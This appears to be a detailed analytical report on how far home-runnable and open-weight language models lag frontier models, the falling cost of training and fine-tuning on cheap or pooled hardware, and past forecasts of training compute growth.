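The first three results are not independent, because the index included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The lag was longest where people judged the answers, but on that measure small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80.

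Epoch's data end in August 2025. One of the last small models included, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, was released in July 2025 and scored 53 on the index. That put it just above OpenAI's o1, which scored 52 and was released nearly eight months earlier, in December 2024. But no small model in the data had matched o1 on any of the other three benchmarks.

The size limits also apply better to short conversations than to long ones. Epoch notes that a reasoning model can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the cache to about 16 GB. By the same formula, the RTX 5090 could then hold only about 25 billion parameters, though newer models with smaller caches partly avoid this problem.

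The card's price has also risen since Epoch's study, which put it at under $2,500. By November 2026, $2,500 would buy only an RTX 5080, whose 16 GB of memory would hold 12 or 13 billion parameters under Epoch's assumptions.

### Home-sized models in late 2026

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, on 4 December 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports that it scores 25 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index (*35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发*, 2026). That is five points more than Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model from August that is small enough to run at home, and three fewer than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 at its highest effort setting and scored 35 even at low effort.

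These scores are hard to convert into a lag in months because the tests in the index keep changing. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1 but 20 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*.

The gap can be estimated roughly with the company's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. Nanbeige4.3-3B, a model small enough for a phone, scores 15 on version 5 and 281 on the Progress Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters* (2026). The much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 and 337. Qwen4-35B-A3B would score about 300, interpolating between the two. Closed models must have passed that level by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 became the first publicly available one to reach 323. Qwen4-35B-A3B therefore probably trails the frontier by at least six months, and possibly by much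 more.

Whether the model fits on one gaming card depends on which of its parameters the card has to hold. Qwen's download page for it on Hugging Face lists 57 billion parameters. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* explains that about 20 billion of these are a table of values for short sequences of tokens and another 2 billion help the model predict several tokens at once. At 0.54 bytes each, all 57 billion would take 31 GB and leave almost no working space on an RTX 5090. The main 35 billion would take 19 GB. A user could probably keep the table in the computer's main memory, because the model needs only a few of its entries for each token.

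### The best open-weight models

The open models reported to be only a few months behind are usually much larger than those that run at home. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight models with earlier closed models on the Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

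Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but very few people can run it at home. It has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits each, they would take up 1,500 GB, about as much memory as 47 RTX 5090 graphics cards have.

Estimates of the open-weight lag also depend on the tests. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, the day for which Raschka calculated 93 days. Dborin did not trust the projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates those with public questions from those with private ones:

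| Source | Measure | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks, to June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

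A single release can also change the lag by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Raschka gives 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, but uses a different index.

### Why small models keep improving

Small models take less computing power to run, so developers now train them on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. For a model of that size, DeepMind's scaling formula predicts a loss of 2.13 with 20 tokens per parameter and 1.94 with Meta's amount, close to the 1.92 it predicts for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Even with unlimited text, the smaller model's predicted loss falls only to 1.87.

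Developers also improve small models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek did this with Qwen2.5 32B, using answers from its much larger reasoning model R1. In Epoch AI's data, the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 26 to 41. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 47% to 62%, but its score on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, rose only from 70% to 74%. The student probably learned R1's way of working through problems more than new facts.

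Reinforcement learning can also turn a small model into a reasoning model. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, trained this way, reached 48 on the same index in March 2025. Part of the gain from either method comes from longer answers, so the user has to wait longer.

Better graphics cards have helped too. Moving from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised Epoch's limit on model size by more than 40%, mostly because the newer card has a third more memory.

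### The falling price of a fixed score

The price of using hosted models is another measure of how quickly abilities become affordable. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token from any provider. It then estimates how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025, using the best-value models at each date.

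The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). It fell 4.7-fold on programming tasks, but with only 13 data points the interval includes a price increase. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost fell about 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Competition and cheaper chips explain some of this. Any company can host an open-weight model, which leaves little room for profit, and the cost of reaching a given score with such models fell about 4.6-fold a year. After removing the fall in hardware prices, the team attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better methods. Unlike competition and cheaper chips, better methods benefit people who already own a graphics card, although some of the gain comes from mixture-of-experts designs, which save arithmetic but not memory.

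Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and wrote longer answers. Higher spending accounted for roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond. Home users can't assign more chips to a harder question as a data centre can, so they have to wait longer for the answer.

### Benchmark tuning, missing facts and long tasks

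A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on similar questions, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks this is more likely with small open models and expects their real lag to be somewhat longer than its figures. Open-weight models have a longer lag on private benchmarks, which supports this view, although that comparison covers models of all sizes.

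Artificial Analysis found something similar when it revised its index. In version 5, which bases 60% of the score on private tests or tests with hidden answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12. Tuning may not explain all of the increase, since the company also replaced several tests with harder ones.

Small models have less room to store facts. The score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with no penalty for declining to answer. Qwen3.8-27B gets 17% of the questions right and gives a wrong answer to 29% of the rest, for a score of −6. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, so it must answer at least 48% of the questions correctly.

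A model's score depends on more than its size. Nanbeige4.3-3B scores −3 with less than a sixth of Qwen3.8-27B's parameters. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B does slightly better still, at −2, according to Artificial Analysis. All three are far behind Claude. A search tool can supply some missing facts, but the model still has to detect that they are missing.

Home-sized models do worst on long tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science gives a model 70 scientific research tasks to carry out on a computer, and a task counts only if the result passes every check. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these scores:

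| Model | Score | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% | Open-weight from November |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20% | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13% | Open-weight, the best already released |
| Most other open-weight models | under 10% | Open-weight |

So no home-sized model in the test scored above 13%. The gap was smaller on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of real programming tasks, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and the best open-weight model 28%.

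Small models also tend to need many tokens. Nanbeige4.3-3B wrote 121,000 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. A flagship phone running a model of that size at 25 to 30 tokens a second would take more than an hour per task, even without slowing down from heat. The estimated lag of 6 to 12 months is therefore reasonable for short questions but probably too short for obscure facts and long tasks.

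### Whether large budgets lose their advantage

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the advantage of large budgets will eventually shrink. "Meek" models are those trained or run on a small, fixed budget. The argument relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before.

In their model, the loss is

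L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is the training compute, adjusted for better methods. Both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Better chips give everyone 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better methods make it 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective computation therefore grows 3.9x a year. The large developer also spends 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective computation grows 14x. After *t* years, the difference between their losses is

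0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

which rises at first and then falls:

| Years | Large developer's budget | Small developer's loss above 1.7 | Large developer's loss above 1.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The large developer's advantage peaks after a little over three years. Under the older scaling law from Kaplan's team, it peaks after nine or ten years. In both cases, the small developer eventually comes close to a rival that spends far more, because neither can get below a loss of 1.7.

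The same paper predicts even faster convergence for people who only run models. It assumes that a fixed sum per token can run a model effectively nine times as large each year. Training compute rises with the square of model size, so this is worth at least 81 times as much training compute, compared with 14 for the frontier. Somebody who keeps the same card gains less, because they benefit only from better methods. The threefold gain in *The Price of Progress* would be worth 9 times as much training compute, less than the frontier's 14.

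The argument assumes that everyone can use the best methods, that past trends continue, and that all models learn to predict the same kind of text. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so the first assumption is doubtful. The argument also assumes that small differences in loss mean small differences in ability. The paper calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% risk of error. At the peak in the table, 13 tokens would be enough. After 15 years the observer would need about 80, which is still only a short paragraph.

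Small differences can also add up over a long task. If one model gets 95% of steps right and another 90%, the first will complete 20 steps without a mistake 36% of the time and the second 12%. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where large developers keep their advantage longer on tasks with more steps. They accept that their model might not hold for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let developers use more computation to teach AI systems new skills instead of training them to imitate the same text more closely. In contests such as cyberattack and defence, even a slight advantage may decide who wins.

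Large companies also gain from every improvement in efficiency, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). If the cost of training a given model falls to a tenth, more people can afford it, but a company with a large budget can use the same saving to train a better one. So new abilities still appear first at the companies with the most computing power, even as older abilities spread.

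Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes open models as always catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their many users.

The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, but when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap looked constant or was growing. Scores on an old benchmark also converge because no model can score above 100%. The meek-models argument therefore looks strong for any fixed task, such as summarising a document, because a home model will eventually do it well enough. The argument is much weaker for predicting that home models will match the best models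 on whatever people value most at the time.

### Limits on dangerous abilities

A short lag gives governments and companies little time to prepare for a dangerous new ability before it spreads. While only a few companies have models with that ability, they can refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse. Once a model's parameters are public, nobody can recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before the ability spreads a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few large developers.

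Someone with money can rent enough chips to run a very large model, so for them the lag of the best open-weight models matters more than the lag of home-sized ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Home-sized models extend such abilities to people who cannot rent servers or want to leave no record with a cloud company. These models may be slow to gain abilities that depend on long tasks or rare knowledge, so a benchmark lag of 6 to 12 months is a poor guide to when they will pose any particular danger. Developers may also have stronger models that they have not yet released, which would give them more time than the public dates suggest.

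Limits on training compute hardly affect small models directly. A model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and even a conventional 27-billion-parameter model would need about 62 trillion. Distillation can transfer abilities from a model above the threshold to one far below it. Regulators can therefore use thresholds to identify the developers likely to reach a dangerous ability first, but not to stop that ability from spreading later. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators may also need to control data, algorithms and research breakthroughs, or monitor AI use far more widely.

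## Attempts to train models on cheap hardware

A home computer that can run a model usually can't train one that size. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with 2 for running the model in 16-bit numbers. The parameter takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, which shows how to change it to reduce the error, takes another 2. The other 12 hold a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages of its past gradients. So a 32 GB RTX 5090 can train a model with at most 2 billion parameters this way, and fewer in practice, because training also has to store intermediate results for the text being processed.

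The difference in arithmetic between training a model and running it is far larger. Training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer with the finished model takes 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, so training took as much arithmetic as writing 45 billion of these answers.

### Retraining GPT-2

People often test how cheaply they can train a model by trying to match OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, has published two free programs, llm.c and nanochat, that reproduce GPT-2's abilities. The nanochat *Leaderboard* sets the target at GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests.

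| Date | Run | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat, first version | 8 H100s | 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| February 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 2.76 hours | about $66 |
| June 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

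Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for 2019 and January 2026. The llm.c figures come from *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (Best of AI, 2024), which notes that Karpathy had not tested that model thoroughly. Willison's *nanochat* gives the time for the first version and a rent of about $24 an hour for eight H100s. The last two costs are also based on that rent. The June record is the least certain because it comes from an AI-generated log, *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026).

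In a related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, people race to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s. According to modded-nanogpt, the project that keeps the records, this took 45 minutes at the start, in May 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports times of 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 people up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). Wang (2026) reported the newest record, 77.34 seconds, in June.

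### How much came from better methods

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* attributes the drop to better chips, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

A rough calculation from rental prices suggests that better methods, data and software lowered the cost more than cheaper hardware did. Karpathy puts a TPU v3 at $8 an hour and an H100 at $3, and the H100's 16-bit peak is about eight times that of a single TPU v3 chip. A dollar of rent therefore bought about 21 times as much peak speed in 2026 as in 2019, which leaves a factor of 28 for methods, data and software. That factor may be larger, because Google's $8 rented a board of four chips in 2019. If OpenAI used 32 boards, cheaper hardware explains only a factor of 5, which leaves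 about 110 for everything else.

The speedrun separates hardware gains from other gains more cleanly because the hardware stays the same, so its 35-fold gain in two years came entirely from methods and software. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI models to estimate the FLOP in each record run and found that most of the gain came from doing less arithmetic, and a fairly small part from doing it faster, for example with shorter number formats. But contestants tune everything to one small model and one target, and METR cautions that training at this size probably looks very different from training a model with over 100 billion parameters.

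Finding the improvements can also cost far more than using them. In May 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that works on distributed training, had AI agents compete on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimiser, the rule for updating parameters. They beat the human record after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At $3 an hour, that would cost $42,000, about as much as the original GPT-2 run. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but struggled to invent new ones.

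### The same runs on one gaming card

Nearly all of these runs used rented data-centre chips. The January 2026 nanochat run took 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 10,949 seconds, about 50% of the eight H100s' 16-bit peak. At a realistic 40% of its 16-bit peak for training, or 84 teraFLOP/s, an RTX 5090 would need

(4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) / (84 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 515,000 seconds, or 6 days

and about 80 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The 77-second speedrun would take about an hour. For the price of the card in November 2026, a buyer could instead rent eight H100s for the January run about 90 times, so training at home mainly suits people who already own a card.

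lzwjava logged a training run at home on an RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card. The model has 12 layers, half as many as Karpathy's January model, and the whole run would take more than a day.

### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Home users more often fine-tune an existing open-weight model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, makes this affordable by leaving the original parameters unchanged. For a block of parameters *W*, it trains two much smaller blocks, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses

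*W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million parameters. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 parameters, less than 1% of the number in *W*. Only the parameters in *A* and *B* need gradients and running averages. QLoRA, which researchers at the University of Washington introduced in 2023, also stores the frozen parameters as 4-bit numbers.

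For an 8-billion-parameter model with adapters of rank 16 throughout, about 42 million extra parameters, the memory needed before intermediate results is roughly:

| Method | Original parameters | Trained parameters and their running averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 17 GB |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 4–5 GB | 0.7 GB | about 5 GB |

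With QLoRA, an 8 GB card can fine-tune this model on short texts, and an RTX 5090 can probably fine-tune one with 32 billion parameters. Training time is rarely a problem. Frozen parameters need no gradients of their own, so the arithmetic is reduced to about four FLOP per parameter per token. Training on 10 million tokens, about 7.5 million words, would take an RTX 5090 roughly an hour.

Fine-tuning works well for changing a model's tone, the format of its answers, how readily it refuses requests or its skill at a narrow task. It is much worse at adding broad knowledge, so an adapter won't turn a model small enough to run at home into a frontier one. Biderman and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that LoRA at its usual low ranks learned programming and mathematics less well than full fine-tuning, but kept more of the model's other abilities.

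People can also share the work of fine-tuning a model too large for their own graphics card. With Petals, a user loads some of a model's layers and uses the rest on other people's computers. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) sped up such shared training more than 40-fold over 200-megabit connections by compressing the data the machines send each other.

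### Training over the internet

Several groups have tried to train whole models by pooling distant machines. In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a copy of the model, trains on different text and exchanges its gradients with the others after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second. At that speed, one exchange for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 would take about 8 days, and the full run of 235,000 exchanges would take 5,000 years.

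One remedy is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each machine trains its own copy for many steps and then sends only the total change. The machines average these changes and continue training from the result. DeepMind's researchers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024, exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. Its machines trained for about 38 minutes, then spent 8 minutes exchanging updates.

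Compression reduces the traffic further. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so the message was 64 × 32/14, or about 146, times smaller than a full update at 32 bits per value. Each participant added what it had left out to its next update, so the information was delayed rather than lost. Because participants exchanged updates only every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times smaller than if they had sent full updates at every step. Exchanges took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, although the model was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1. A newer method, *SPICE* (2026), sends fewer values to more participants and gets better results when communication is tightly limited.

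These are the main runs, with training compute calculated from parameters and tokens where the developer gave no figure:

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups, each with at least 8 B200s |
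| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Mostly gaming and workstation cards |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s |

Covenant-72B was the largest known run by computation as of late 2026. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, considers it a standard model for 2023 or 2024. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest run of its time, but it scored 24.2% on MMLU in Lidin's tests, no better than guessing among the four choices.

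Orion-100B had more parameters but hardly any training. Cruz describes it in *Orion-100B* as a test of whether the system works, and says its developers stopped it after about two days because of the cost. The network that trained Covenant-72B has since moved to other projects, including a 110-billion-parameter model that still has random parameters, according to greyAll in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

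### Which runs used consumer machines

Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but each participant needed at least eight B200 data-centre chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. INTELLECT-1 and Orion-100B also used data-centre chips, and only Pluralis-8B relied heavily on consumer cards.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model for 40 days in May and June 2026. They split it into seven stages, so that no machine had to hold all of it, and passed intermediate results between stages over the internet. Uncompressed, the results for each 4,096-token text would take 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, but the model's design restricts them to a form 100 times smaller. Every 20 steps, machines working on the same stage averaged a random 5% of their parameters in the background, so training didn't have to pause.

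The training run used 330 contributed machines, 55% of which were RTX 4090s and 5090s. Training continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of peak speed, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s.

The machines were probably not typical home computers. To join, a machine needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory and a 200-megabit connection. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, which suggests that many of the gaming cards were in servers or rented workstations. Pluralis, the company behind the run, also supplied all the machines for the first and last stages and some for the others. Contributors probably provided only about half of the total speed.

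About $65,000 of rented H100s, at $3 an hour and 40% utilisation, could have done all the arithmetic in the run. The team admitted at most 60 outside machines at a time, and two thirds of the 612 applicants never got in, so a shortage of volunteers did not limit the run. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists further obstacles, including firewalls that block incoming connections, incompatible software, and slow cards that hold up fast ones.

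Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because they can generate attempts at a problem with little communication between them. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for training QwQ-32B further.

### How far such training can grow

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, but were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. It expects communication methods to allow much larger, though somewhat less efficient, runs. With DiLoCo, one such method, going from one to eight participants has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times the computation to reach the same result.

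The harder problem is gathering enough chips. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the most of any volunteer computing project. At that speed, it could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that the training networks of late 2025 could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but probably won't catch up with frontier training runs this decade.

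Growth since then has been slower than Epoch AI's trend of a 20-fold rise each year. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience, whereas 20-fold growth would have led to a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by late 2026. One year is too short to show that the trend has ended, but the 20-fold rate now looks too high to use in a forecast.

### Pooling the world's phones

Phones seem to offer a much larger reserve. Makers shipped roughly 1.25 billion of them in 2025. Suppose each can do 20 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a generous average given that more than 500 million of them cost less than $200. Together they would reach

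(1.25 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2.5 × 10²² operations per second

or about 12.6 million H100-equivalents. That is close to the 13 million or so that AI chip sales added in 2025, and about a third of all those sold by September 2026.

Training could use almost none of this computing power. A phone with 4 GB of free memory could hold the data needed to train 250 million parameters, so a single copy of a 72-billion-parameter model would need almost 300 phones. Each phone would have to pass its results to the next over a connection more than 100,000 times slower than the links inside an NVIDIA cabinet. For a model the size of Pluralis-8B, sending the uncompressed results for one 4,096-token text would take 11 seconds at 60 megabits a second. Many neural processing units also use whole-number arithmetic, which suits inference better than training.

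Heat and availability reduce the total further. The iPhone 16 Pro lost 41% of its speed in a sustained test, and most owners would lend a phone only while it charged overnight. If 1% of owners took part for eight hours a day, at 60% of peak speed, the 12.6 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 25,000, before accounting for time lost to communication. The largest AI data centre had 60 times that capacity by November 2026. The 25,000 figure may be optimistic, since the volunteer computing project Folding@home reached a peak equal to about 2,500 H100s running at their maximum 16-bit speed.

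### One card and the training of GPT-4

At the same 84 teraFLOP/s, a single RTX 5090 running without a break would need these times to match the arithmetic of well-known runs:

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| nanochat, January 2026 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6 days |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 12 years |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 117 years |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (rough estimate) | 7,900 years |

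The card also couldn't hold the larger models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and training it in the ordinary way would take 2,800 GB of memory, the combined memory of 88 of these cards.

Matching GPT-3's abilities today would take less computation than OpenAI used in 2020. If methods have improved as much for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, by a factor of 28 to 110, one card with 32 GB of memory would need one to four years to do the training. This assumes that a model small enough to train on that card could reach GPT-3's level. With ordinary training, such a model could have at most 2 billion parameters.

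## Forecasts of training capacity

People have been forecasting the growth of training compute since 2018. Some early forecasts were too high and others too low, and the recent ones have mostly been too low.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5x a year. They did not predict when the trend would end, but warned against assuming it would stop soon. Their last data point was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017 that took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Had growth continued at that rate, the largest run of mid-2020 would have used about 10²⁶ FLOP, over 300 times as much as GPT-3. The largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, nearly 50,000 times as much as Grok 4.

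Much of the early growth came from one-time steps, such as moving from a couple of gaming cards to large clusters of specialised chips. Training AlphaGo Zero also took an unusual amount of computation for its time, about half as much as GPT-3 used almost three years later. A trend line ending with it was therefore bound to be too steep.

Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy made a more careful forecast in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double every two years, and the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half. These inputs imply roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, very close to the estimate for Grok 4. Her spending figure was also about right, since Grok 4's computation would cost about $1 billion at $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

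Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 already look too low. They imply growth of only 1.9x a year and a training run of about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030. The largest data centre of November 2026 could do half that computation in 90 days. She also assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but most later estimates of the halving time are under a year.

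In *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive AI Progress?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University predicted that growth in training compute would slow. They calculated that if OpenAI's trend continued, by about 2026 the largest training run would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. They were right that the trend couldn't last, and it had already ended. But they expected cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties to force developers to rely much less on extra computation. Instead, training compute rose about 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, because investors paid far more than the industry's earlier budgets suggested.

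In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. The estimate assumed that training compute would grow 4x a year, which would have taken the largest runs to about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. The largest runs of 2026 were probably about that size, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

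The same forecast was too low for electricity, putting the capacity of American AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts by 2030. The AI chips running worldwide in September 2026 probably needed at least that much, and over 70% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States. The American total was probably already above 20 gigawatts, then, and it could pass 30 in 2027.

Forecasts of spending have been too low as well. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that eight large cloud companies would spend more than $520 billion on buildings and equipment. A year later the same firm forecast $957 billion for nine companies, the original eight plus ByteDance, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion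 in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Some of that increase reflects higher prices, so the forecasts of computing power were not as far off as the forecasts of spending.

### Growth of 5x or 2.5x a year

Training runs and chip sales are growing at very different rates. The computation in frontier training runs has grown about 5x a year, but Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, five years at each rate gives

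(5 × 10²⁶) × 5⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

(5 × 10²⁶) × 2.5⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The first result is 32 times the second. That is about the ratio between the training compute of Grok 4 and that of GPT-4.

Both lines can be checked against the largest data centres. Colossus 2, the largest in November 2026, could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 16-bit arithmetic in a 90-day run at 40% utilisation.

The table compares the two growth rates with what the largest site could do in 90 days. The figure for January 2028 assumes that Meta's Hyperion has reached its planned 3.7 million H100-equivalents.

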